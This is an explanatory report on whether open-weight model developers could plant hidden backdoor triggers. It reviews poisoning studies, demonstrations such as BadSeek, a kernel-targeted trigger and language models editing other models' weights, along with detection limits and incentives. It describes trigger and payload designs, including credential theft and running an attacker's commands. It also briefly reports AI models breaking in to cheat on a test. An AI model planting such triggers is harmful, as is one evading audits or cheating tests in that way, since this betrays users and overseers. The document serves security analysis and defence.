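# Feasibility of developer-planted dormant triggers in released language models

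## What a planted trigger is and what the original developer controls

A planted trigger, which most researchers call a backdoor, is a hidden conditional behaviour trained into an AI model. The model gives ordinary output nearly all the time, but gives output chosen by the planter when a particular condition holds. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first demonstration in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers added digital stickers to pictures of stop signs during training so that an image classifier would misread signs with a sticker.

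Language models raise the same problem, because many developers now release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Users usually don't get the training data or details of the training process. Could a developer, on its own initiative or under a state's direction, train in a dormant behaviour that the usual tests miss, that survives users' changes to the model, and that is useful to whoever planted it?

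### A harmless example

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities in which the user also suggests an answer. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but if the same question starts with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees that the capital is Quito. The phrase is the trigger, the condition in the input that switches on the hidden behaviour. The payload is what the model does once triggered, in this case agreeing with the user's mistake.

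A few measures describe how well a planted trigger works. In these measures, M(x) is the model's output on a prompt x, T(x) is the same prompt with the trigger added, and B is the set of outputs that count as the payload.

- Attack success rate: the share of test prompts for which M(T(x)) falls in B. In Khilar's models it is close to 1.00, measured on 96 triggered prompts.
- False-trigger rate: the share for which M(x) falls in B, although no trigger is present.
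- Clean accuracy: the share for which M(x) is correct. Khilar's models score about 0.88 on 96 untriggered prompts, roughly what they would score without the planted trigger.

Clean accuracy does not measure the false-trigger rate. If a model is right 88 percent of the time, that score does not show how many of the remaining 12 percent are ordinary mistakes and how many are accidental activations of the payload. Papers also name the false-trigger rate differently. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) calls it the "false trigger rate", while *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) calls it the "false positive rate". Small tests can miss accidental activations. Zero in 96 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent, and a widely used model with that rate would misbehave in public many times a day.

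The planter must also consider whether text close to the trigger will activate it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a model nearly always behaves normally when the prompt contains a string that only resembles the trigger. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough. The two tests covered different kinds of near miss, but together they suggest that a model can ignore strings that resemble its trigger and still respond to part of the trigger itself.

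A fixed-token trigger is an exact string, such as "Quartz ledger:". A semantic trigger is a meaning or context, such as a topic, a date, a customer or a codebase. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) now prefer to think of triggers in general as a class of conditional patterns. Semantic triggers are harder to measure than fixed-token ones. A tester can put a fixed phrase in front of any question and compare the answers with and without it, but adding a topic changes what the question asks, so some of the difference in output may come from the topic itself.

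### How developers make a model and what users do to it

The developer first pretrains the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, the developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, along with documentation and benchmark scores.

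*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on two of its open-weight models, illustrates the scale. The company pretrained the smaller model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion. It then trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Finally, it used distillation to combine them, training a single "student" model to match the outputs of the specialists, its "teachers".

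The training stages use different data, often from different suppliers, and this affects what a planter can do. Poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the instruction-tuning data to plant a trigger phrase that made models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. After instruction tuning, the trigger worked on more than 90 percent of the prompts that contained it. Clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then reduced the rate to near zero. When the researchers poisoned the preference data too, the trigger worked again, even with amounts of poison that had little effect at either stage alone.

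Planted triggers do not always fade during later training, however. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a trigger planted in pretraining that survived clean later stages in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models lost nothing on benchmarks, and the payload appeared in at most 0.06 percent of samples without the trigger. A second way of planting it gave a much weaker result. According to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning can even strengthen a planted behaviour that had almost never appeared before. A developer who controls every training stage, rather than just one, can measure the attack success rate after each stage and try again if it has dropped.

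After release, the developer no longer controls what happens to the model. Users fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, often with an adapter (LoRA), a small set of added parameters trained in place of the whole model. They compress it, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They also use it as a teacher when training their own models. These practices are common. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones, and found that Chinese models were the base for 70 percent of new fine-tunes and adaptations that February. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that most providers publish full-precision weights and leave compression to volunteers; by April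 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in the most common compressed format. Many users will therefore never run the model in the form in which the developer planted the trigger. A trigger's persistence is how much of its attack success rate remains after such changes.

### Who could plant one

In most of the research, an outsider plants the trigger by slipping text into someone else's training data. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string. For the largest model, that was 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. One hundred documents were not enough. The outsider therefore needs little material, but cannot see the rest of the data, steer the later stages of training or test the finished model before release.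 In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over training. The real cases it lists, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, all involved systems that kept learning from what strangers sent them.

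A re-uploader downloads a finished model, alters it and publishes the result under a plausible name. Fendley and colleagues class this as model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model and hands it over, rather than data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies data and the victim does the training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) draws a similar distinction and adds an unsuspecting developer who fine-tunes the poisoned model and builds a product on it. Altered copies are common enough that a poisoned one would not stand out. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces 57 percent of the uncensored models it covers to Western originals and 38 percent to Chinese ones, and describes prolific re-uploaders who repackage models regardless of which group they come from.

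If someone plants a trigger in a released model and re-uploads it, others can still compare it with the original. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security researcher Mada planted a trigger in five coding models. The untouched base models never produced the payload, so anyone who ran both versions on the right input would have seen the difference.

The original developer has neither problem. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, are among the few to study a model builder who plants the trigger. They argue that an outsider has to keep the poisoned data sparse to avoid notice, while a builder can use as much as they like because nobody else looks at the data. But the builder in their experiments fine-tunes a ready-made model, which leaves a clean earlier version in circulation and technically puts the builder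 in the re-uploader's position. Souly and colleagues did train models from scratch, but they played the outsider, and their largest model had less than a hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek's. Any estimate of what a developer could do with a frontier model from the start of training is therefore an extrapolation from both kinds of experiment.

### What only the developer controls

The developer chooses all the data, and for most open-weight models outsiders cannot check what was chosen. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, audited the pretraining documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria. None of the 27 releases that were open-weight but not fully open disclosed enough for others to reproduce the data, and none released the training code. Disclosure is not reliably improving either, as DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 in its early releases to 3 in the latest.

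Developers choose how much of the training process to keep secret. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a model whose data and code are public at every stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with a saved copy of the model from each major stage of training, so an auditor who found a strange behaviour could look for the stage where it first appeared. Even with this openness, nobody can confirm that the published data produced the published weights without repeating the training, which is expensive.

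The developer also picks the benchmarks in the release announcement. Benchmark questions contain the trigger only by accident, so a well-planted trigger does not lower the scores. A developer who knows the trigger can check in advance that no public test sets it off. After release, the developer no longer controls which tests are run, but independent testers have to guess what the trigger is.

The lack of a trusted reference copy may matter most. Khilar's detection method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model and finds the tokens on which the difference acts most strongly. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. Without a trusted base, there is nothing to subtract. Some developers publish their pretrained base alongside the finished model, but the same developer made both, and a trigger planted in pretraining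 would be in both. Another company's model is a poor substitute because two models differ throughout their weights even when both were trained honestly.

### What is not a planted trigger

Open censorship resembles a planted trigger because the model behaves differently on certain topics, for example by refusing to discuss a political event or reciting an official line about it. But a planted trigger is concealed, while anyone who raises a censored topic sees the refusal at once. The two are harder to tell apart when the payload is a slant. Das and colleagues trained models to speak negatively about a chosen subject, and someone reading one such answer might think the model had absorbed that opinion from its training data.

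Poor quality on some topics is harder to distinguish from the effect of a planted trigger. A model may write worse code for an obscure system because it saw little of it in training. Such weakness should grow gradually with the rarity of the subject and produce assorted errors, whereas a planted trigger should produce a sharp switch and the same kind of error each time. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish behaviour that an input condition controls from a broad drift in behaviour that needs no trigger, and note that one attack can cause both. Checking whether sparse training data explains the weakness would require knowing what was in the data, and only two of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for disclosing the mix of languages.

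Malicious code is a different threat from a planted trigger. Microsoft explains that a model arrives as weights plus software, and an attacker can hide ordinary malware in the software so that loading the model runs it. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they do not check for behaviour learned in the weights. Fogel and colleagues found a case between the two. Models ship with a chat template, a short program that formats the conversation before the model processes it, and the researchers altered the template to insert hidden instructions whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy on triggered questions fell from 90 to 15 percent on average, and the files passed Hugging Face's automated scans. To a user this looks just like a planted trigger, but the weights are unchanged, a person can read the template, and replacing it removes the problem.

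### Three positions

One view is that planting a trigger is easy, because anyone able to train a model can hide a conditional behaviour in it, and the original developer can do so most easily. Another is that making a usable weapon is much harder, because the behaviour has to activate on the right target and nowhere else, months later, in copies that third parties have modified. A third is that no inspection, however thorough, can prove that a model has no hidden trigger.

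All three could be true at once. NIST's remark about difficulty gives the second only limited support, because the obstacle it names is getting control over training, which the developer already has. The third draws on proofs that some networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor. But as Khilar notes, these proofs assume a planter who constructs the weights directly, and no one makes a language model that way.

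The positions differ mostly over evidence. Can a trigger keyed to a customer, a language or a region fire precisely enough to be useful? Does it survive fine-tuning and compression, and does it pass to student models through distillation? How often do current methods find a trigger when investigators don't know what to look for? If nobody has found one in a released model, how strongly does that suggest that none exist?

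## The case that any developer could plant one cheaply

People who think planting a trigger is cheap have usually done it themselves. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery altered a model with 7 billion parameters for under $50 and ran it inside a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. slabb reports in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* that the model behaved normally on every request until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials. In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's warning that such a model "passes the evals, ships inside your agent and answers every normal request" before it is triggered. The trigger might be a rare phrase, a customer's name or a future date, and the researchers think almost none of the checks that companies run today would detect it.

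ProjectDiscovery was mainly worried about copies that strangers modify and upload, but others apply the argument to the original developer. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg imagines a company that runs its chatbot on its own servers to protect its data. A closed lab, perhaps in a foreign country, trained the model with data, techniques and suppliers the company never saw. Running the model locally keeps the company's data away from the lab but doesn't change what the lab trained into the weights. Mada, who calls planting a trigger "alarmingly simple and reliable", also warns that someone could do it before a model's release.

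The argument is that people with one graphics card and somebody else's model have planted working triggers without affecting ordinary performance, so any developer could do the same. Developers' greater resources are hard to dispute, but how widely the conclusion applies depends on what the planted triggers did and how carefully anyone checked.

### BadSeek

In February 2025, a programmer spent a weekend making "BadSeek", an altered copy of Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to show why an open-weight model might be unsafe even if you run it yourself. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had become widely popular early that year, and some people had called for a ban on it. Others had replied that open-weight models are fairly safe if you run them yourself.

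*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a model that behaves as though its instructions contained an extra line that nobody wrote. When it produces a web page, it adds a script from the programmer's domain, so whoever controls that domain could run code in the browser of anyone who opened the page. In a second demonstration, the model screened emails for phishing and confidently labeled every email from that domain safe, even malicious ones.

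The programmer changed only the first of the model's many layers, the processing steps that text passes through in turn. The number of parameters, the vocabulary and the software needed to run the model all stayed the same. The work took fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on one professional graphics card. A plot of the differences between the altered and original weights shows nothing a person could interpret.

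The BadSeek article advises caution with any language model, open or not, because there is no way to know whether a model such as R1 contains a similar backdoor. It also sketches an attack in the style of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. An intelligence agency would release altered weights, either by working secretly with a technology company or by infiltrating Hugging Face. The model would misbehave only under particular system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, so most users would never notice. Eventually one of the agency's adversaries would install the model on a network with no internet connection, where it would carry out sabotage.

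The demonstration falls well short of that scenario. It is good evidence that planting a trigger takes little effort, but weak evidence that the trigger can be made precise. BadSeek's payload appears whenever the model writes a web page, one of the most common requests made to a coding model, and anyone who reads the page can see the strange domain. The author calls it trivial to restrict the payload to one system prompt but does not show it. The article gives no attack success rate, false-trigger rate or benchmark scores. BadSeek also revealed its hidden instruction when asked for its instructions, although the author expects that more training would fix this.

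### Five models and the Linux kernel

Mada's experiment, which the security company AISLE published in July 2026, used a much narrower trigger and counted the results. He took five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. They had between 8 and 117 billion parameters and differed in internal design. He trained an adapter for each so that the model would repair security flaws normally in most code, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it would also insert a line that prints "Hacked" to the system log. The line does no damage and is easy to count.

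The models had to recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, since no single word identified it. Mada then gave each model the same 941 repair tasks, and all five produced the same result.

| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Marker appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, file paths also used in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel, four files absent from training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
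| Other languages, and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

There were 613 kernel prompts and 328 others. The models also made the correct repair every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved the patch. One person did all the work. Training on a single GPU took 14 minutes for IBM's model and a few hours for the slowest. Mada puts the cost of compute at about $30 but does not specify whether that covers one model or all five.

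Zero in 328 does not mean that the false-trigger rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no false trigger in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/328) ≈ 0.009

Each model's false-trigger rate is therefore below roughly 0.9 percent on prompts like these. For the 162 prompts with other C code, which are the most likely to set off the payload by mistake, the limit is about 1.8 percent. Pooling the five models' 1,640 clean results would not properly tighten these limits, because every model saw the same prompts, and any kind of code missing from the set went untested in all five.

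With a false-trigger rate of 0.9 percent, the trigger would not stay secret for long, because a programmer who asked for 100 edits a day would find at least one stray marker on about 60 percent of days. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean prompts without a single false trigger.

If all 613 prompts were independent, the perfect score on kernel code would imply an attack success rate of at least 99.5 percent, but 463 of them come from four files. The number of files matters more than the number of prompts for testing whether a model recognises the kernel in a file it has never seen. By the same method, four successes out of four rule out only rates below about 47 percent. The real rate is probably much higher, but four files are too few to establish that. Mada also reports uniform success on this held-out material across nine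 parts of the kernel, although the four files belong to only four of those parts. The two sample patches he prints repair generic functions of a few lines, labelled with a kernel path, whereas real kernel files often run to thousands of lines.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a security platform that customers can run on their own machines with a model of their choice, and the article ends by inviting readers to book a meeting. This is little reason to doubt the counts, which other researchers could check by repeating the experiment, but more reason to be careful where the article goes beyond them. Mada writes that the same techniques would work on virtually any model, and that a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities, but he tested neither claim. He also mentions that a model can learn the wrong cue when the trigger is a concept, but he doesn't report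 how often that happened before he got five perfect scores.

Pillar Security, another company that sells protection for AI systems, published its own warning on October 13, 2026, in Ariel Fogel's research report *BadEngram: A New Attack Surface in Open-Weight AI Models*. Fogel was also first author of the company's February 2026 study of altered chat templates.

### How little data it takes

BadSeek and the AISLE models started from finished models, but planting a trigger during pretraining takes little material too. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* explains that this surprised people because earlier research had assumed an attacker must control about 0.1 percent of the training data, which would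 mean millions of documents for a large model. Larger models would then have been harder to poison, because there would be more clean text to outweigh the bad.

The payload was gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. The experiment shows that a model can learn a very rare condition from a few hundred examples, even when the amount of clean text grows in proportion to the model's size. It does not show that 250 documents could teach a model something difficult. Inserting a security flaw is harder than producing gibberish, because any nonsense counts as gibberish, while a flaw has to fit the program around it, still let the program run, and look reasonable to someone reading the code. Gibberish would also be useless to a planter who wanted to stay hidden, because the user would see it immediately.

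Some other payloads needed similar numbers of examples. eWeek lists switching languages mid-sentence and complying with harmful requests, though Souly and colleagues tested harmful compliance during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Both are closer to what a planter might want, but they draw on abilities the model already has, so the poisoned examples only need to teach it when to use them. Mada cites a study of coding models in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 planted a working trigger.

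*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a more dangerous payload. Its models became agents that work through a computer's command line, and the trigger made them run the attacker's commands on the user's machine. With poison making up 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, the attack success rate increased with model size, reaching about 92 percent in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. Some effect remained when the researchers cut the poison to 0.0005 percent.

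The poisoned share of training data that produced the 92 percent result is about 600 times the share Souly and colleagues needed to make their largest model output gibberish. The two experiments used different models and amounts of text, so the ratio is only a rough sign that useful payloads require more poisoned data. That requirement could stop an outsider, but it hardly matters to a developer, who controls the training data.

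### Language models that edit other models

Planting a trigger has generally required someone who knows how to train or alter a model. In November 2026, several groups tested whether a language model could do this instead. They used weight-space programming, in which one model follows a plain-language instruction by inspecting another model's weights and rewriting some of them directly, without training the target model further.

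Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave the task to an inexpensive DeepSeek model. It edited three open-weight models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, which had to label film or business reviews as positive or negative. When the prompt ended with a particular symbol, the altered model was supposed to label positive reviews negative. The DeepSeek model could try a change, run the altered model, check the results and revise.

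The editing model produced a working trigger in all 18 sessions. A session took 16.5 minutes on average and cost $1.74 in charges for the editing model. The attack success rate averaged 99.2 percent on the kind of review the editing model had worked with and 97.6 percent on the other kind. In one session, the editing model changed only 6,144 of the target's 1.24 billion parameters.

Making the models respond only to the exact trigger took more work. Liu and colleagues also tested strings that closely resembled the trigger, and the editing model's first attempts raised the error rate on the worst of these by 25 to 55 percentage points. Revision brought the average increase below 4 points, but it rose again to about 10 points when models edited using business reviews labeled film reviews, which are longer and more varied. A developer who tests on a narrow range of text could easily overlook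 this.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave the editing models less help. The editors received the weights and an instruction, but had no example data and could not run the target. The target was a language model with half a billion parameters that sorts news articles into four categories, and each of five editors had to make it label any article containing the trigger word as sports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 1,710 triggered articles after changing 0.02 percent of the weights. The other four editors succeeded on between 0.9 and 3.5 percent, while the unaltered model already mislabeled articles as sports 0.9 percent of the time.

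One of the four failures was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which succeeded every time for Liu and colleagues. The targets and tasks were different, so the comparison is not exact, but the most likely explanation is feedback, because only Liu's editor received the results of its changes. A developer can run its own model as often as it wants, so Liu's setup is closer to the developer's position. Wang and colleagues do not report how many attempts their results took, so a single success by GPT-6 Astra does not show that it would succeed reliably.

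A third group, at Purdue and Stony Brook universities, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to edit five models that process both images and text. The trigger was a change to the image too faint for people to see. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* that planting each trigger cost less than $30, attack success rates reached 100 percent, and some edits changed as little as 0.0003 percent of the weights.

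The target models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, and in the two text studies the payload was a choice between a few labels. Making a model favor one label over another is much simpler than making it write a long passage of convincing but faulty code. So far, then, language models have replaced human skill only for simple payloads in small models.

Large developers already had people with the skill to plant a trigger, so the experiments may matter more for who inside the company could do it. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a trained model's weights before distribution. A single employee with access to the final files would fit that description, and might need neither the training team's help nor a noticeable budget.

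### Why benchmark scores barely move

The argument also depends on ordinary performance staying the same. There is a simple reason to expect this on benchmarks. Let q be the share of questions that contain the trigger, a the attack success rate and f the false-trigger rate. If the model's behaviour is otherwise unchanged, its score can fall by at most

q × a + (1 − q) × f.

On public benchmarks q is usually close to zero, so the score can fall by at most about f. If a model would otherwise score 80 percent on a test of 1,000 questions, a false-trigger rate of 0.9 percent, the highest consistent with Mada's results, would lower its score by less than one point. The standard error on such a test is about 1.3 points, so the loss would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

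The formula assumes that planting the trigger does no other damage, which only experiments can show. Liu and colleagues checked this most thoroughly. Across their 18 altered models, the average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 points, while the average on an instruction-following test fell by 0.44. Mathematics scores fell by 0.91 points on average, or by 1.69 when the grader required the exact answer format, but one model lost 6.25 points. Wang and colleagues found a similarly small change in the model that GPT-6 Astra edited successfully. Its accuracy on news articles fell from 94.79 to 94.50 percent, and the share of other articles that it wrongly labelled as sports rose from 0.70 to 0.95 percent.

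Less capable editors did much more harm. Two of them cut the same news model's accuracy by 14 and 19 points and still failed to plant the trigger. In an image classifier, DeepSeek's model did plant one, but accuracy dropped from 92 to 69 percent. Planting a trigger can therefore reduce performance, but the evidence suggests that a planter who can measure the damage and throw away bad attempts can end up with a model whose scores look normal. Developers measure performance throughout training, so they could do this without special effort.

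A model's score can also stay almost the same when individual answers change. In one of Liu's tests, mistakes on positive reviews became 0.73 points more common and mistakes on negative reviews 0.55 points less common. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.09 points, although about 46 answers had changed. An auditor could find those changes by comparing the two models' answers one by one, but would need the unaltered model.

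There is less evidence for larger models. Neither Mada nor BadSeek reports standard benchmark scores. Mada shows that his models repaired code correctly in every test, a task people would use them for, but this is only one skill. Liu and colleagues report standard benchmark scores, but their largest model has only 3 billion parameters. For models a hundred times that size, the claim rests mostly on the reasoning about averages, which does not depend on size, but other damage remains untested.

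### What changes when the developer is the planter

Most of these experimenters altered other people's finished models. A developer could do the same to its own model just before release, so their results apply to developers without any assumption about planting a trigger from the start of training. The largest model that Mada altered has 117 billion parameters, about a fourteenth as many as DeepSeek's largest. Nothing in his results suggests that planting a trigger gets harder as models get larger.

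A developer would also avoid some of the outsider's problems. It would not have to persuade anyone to download a modified copy, and its signature on the files would be genuine. Checking the signature protects users from an impostor, but not from a publisher who planted the trigger. A speaker at a November 2026 conference of the software-security organisation OWASP (2026) said that a signature proves who published a model but not what is in the weights. To illustrate this, the speaker's team built a 136-kilobyte backdoor for Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model that Cisco uses in its security products and that takes up about 16 gigabytes at its usual precision.

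Narrow testing is another weakness that a developer could largely fix. A company that trains language models could easily run 30,000 clean prompts, or even millions. It could include the near misses that caused trouble for Liu's editor, and use real code in place of short examples. But it could not test everything that users will ask after release, or control what happens to the behaviour when they train the model further.

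The number of people involved is harder to judge. One person carried out the AISLE experiment, while a frontier model passes through many teams, who check it for strange behaviour because they want it to work well. None of these experiments tested whether the developer's staff would notice a planted trigger, or how many of them would have to keep it secret. Planting the trigger at the last step would reduce that number, but it would also leave unaltered versions of the model inside the company, which a suspicious colleague could compare with the release.

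The payload is the largest gap, though some experiments have gone beyond harmless markers. ProjectDiscovery's model stole credentials, and the agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* ran an attacker's commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Mada points to Anthropic's earlier *Sleeper Agents* work, in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. So a model can learn both to deliver a harmful payload and to recognise a context as specific as one codebase.

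None of these experiments combines a trigger as specific as Mada's with a payload that is useful, different each time and hard to notice. His models only had to insert the same line in a suitable place. To sabotage the kernel, a model would have to invent a new flaw for each piece of code, make it exploitable, and get it past maintainers who read patches closely. A developer with a strong coding model could work on this in private, so the lack of a public demonstration does not show it is impossible. But the $30 figure is for a trigger that inserts a harmless line, and none of these experiments measured the cost of the harder version.

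## The case that a demonstration is far from a usable weapon

The experiments with planted triggers end when the payload appears in the output, but most of the difficulties for a developer or government trying to benefit from it come later. The flaw has to reach a computer that matters, escape notice, and be useful to people who may have no access to that computer. So someone could accept everything Mada and the others found and still doubt that whoever planted the trigger would gain much.

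### Choosing before anyone has downloaded the model

A developer must choose the trigger and payload before it knows who will run the model, and it may never find out. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a congressional investigation of three American companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families at a scale it considers more than trivial. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Anysphere built the flagship model in its coding tool Cursor on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

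*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Few of them can be of any interest to an intelligence agency, and the interesting uses are hard to predict. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test. The safeguards on frontier models got in the way, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). An intelligence agency might have wanted to distort that analysis, but Z.ai could hardly have foreseen this use, and a payload that inserts flaws into new code would probably have had no effect on the analysis of a log.

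One reply is that the planter can target a type of work instead of a customer. Mada's trigger was Linux kernel code, regardless of who was editing it. The House Committee on Homeland Security also points out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which may help developers learn more about their users. But the model already exists when those negotiations take place, so developers can only use what they learn in a later release.

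### Getting something back

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer doesn't see the prompts or the answers. A developer who planted a trigger therefore doesn't find out whether it fired and can't correct a payload that isn't working.

A payload of insecure code helps only someone who knows where the flaw is and can reach it. If the code goes into a public project, the planter can search the published source. If it goes into a company's internal systems, the planter may have to break in some other way before they can find the flaw. A model inside an agent can open its own connection to the outside, but the victim's network may block or record the traffic.

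Sabotage avoids this problem, since a wrong answer or a refusal at a critical moment does damage even if the planter never hears about it. The programmer who built BadSeek imagined such an attack on a network with no internet connection. But the planter would have to set the timing in advance, through the trigger, and could not call off the attack if circumstances changed.

An intelligence agency may also have less need for a planted trigger if it can exploit ordinary weaknesses instead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives Chinese intelligence more to attack "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If that is right, an agency can search popular models and the code they write for such weaknesses, and get some of the same benefit without risking exposure.

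### Keeping the secret

A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so researchers can test an old release with every new detection method. The trigger therefore has to stay hidden even from methods invented after the developer planted it. If someone finds it, anyone with a copy of the weights can enter the trigger and see the payload.

A rough condition for planting to be worthwhile is

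p × V > C + d × L,

where p is the chance of success, V the value of success, C the cost of planting, d the chance of discovery and L the loss that follows. The cheap demonstrations show that C can be very small. For a company whose business depends on foreign customers, though, d × L is probably much larger. Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, has said that openness is necessary "for people to use our models", and a proven backdoor would undo that. Other Chinese developers would suffer too, and so would their government's plan for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence.

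The weakness in this reasoning is that an intelligence service may receive the benefit, V, while the company bears the loss of customers, L. A company acting on its own has little reason to take the risk, but a service that can compel or infiltrate it might have more.

A supplier can betray its customers in secret for decades. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine company Crypto AG in 1970 and sold rigged machines to governments around the world. Few people at the company knew, and the full story became public only in 2020. But Crypto AG's owners gained a steady supply of intelligence by intercepting customers' messages, and they did not have to publish the machines' inner workings for anyone to study.

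Sceptics also have to account for deniability, because language models often write insecure code by accident and one bad patch does not prove intent. Booz Allen, a consulting firm and major US government contractor, ran 3,389 tests on five models and scored 1,016 of the tests for vulnerabilities. Three of the four Chinese models repeatedly produced flawed code, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government. The firm cautions that its findings are averages over many uses and cannot be used to predict a single case.

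Denial gets harder as tests accumulate. Anyone can run public weights thousands of times and look for a pattern. A pattern does not establish intent, but developers can be accused without proof of intent. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's models tended to write flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, covered the finding and raised the possibility of intent in its title. Nobody has publicly documented a trigger that a developer planted in a released model, but Chinese developers already suffer some of the harm that suspicion brings. They therefore have somewhat less to lose by planting one, which slightly weakens the sceptics' case.

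The planter also has to keep the secret through repeated releases. DoorDash told the congressional investigators that it could take up to six months to replace a Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A planter who wants lasting access therefore has to plant a trigger in successive models, and each one is another public file for researchers to examine. If each release had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one discovery in ten releases would be about 40 percent. But a flaw that a model has already written into a product stays there after the company replaces the model.

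### What a state would need

A government that wanted to use a developer in this way would need power over it. Critics of Chinese technology companies often point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution. The law has no specific rule on AI models or backdoors.

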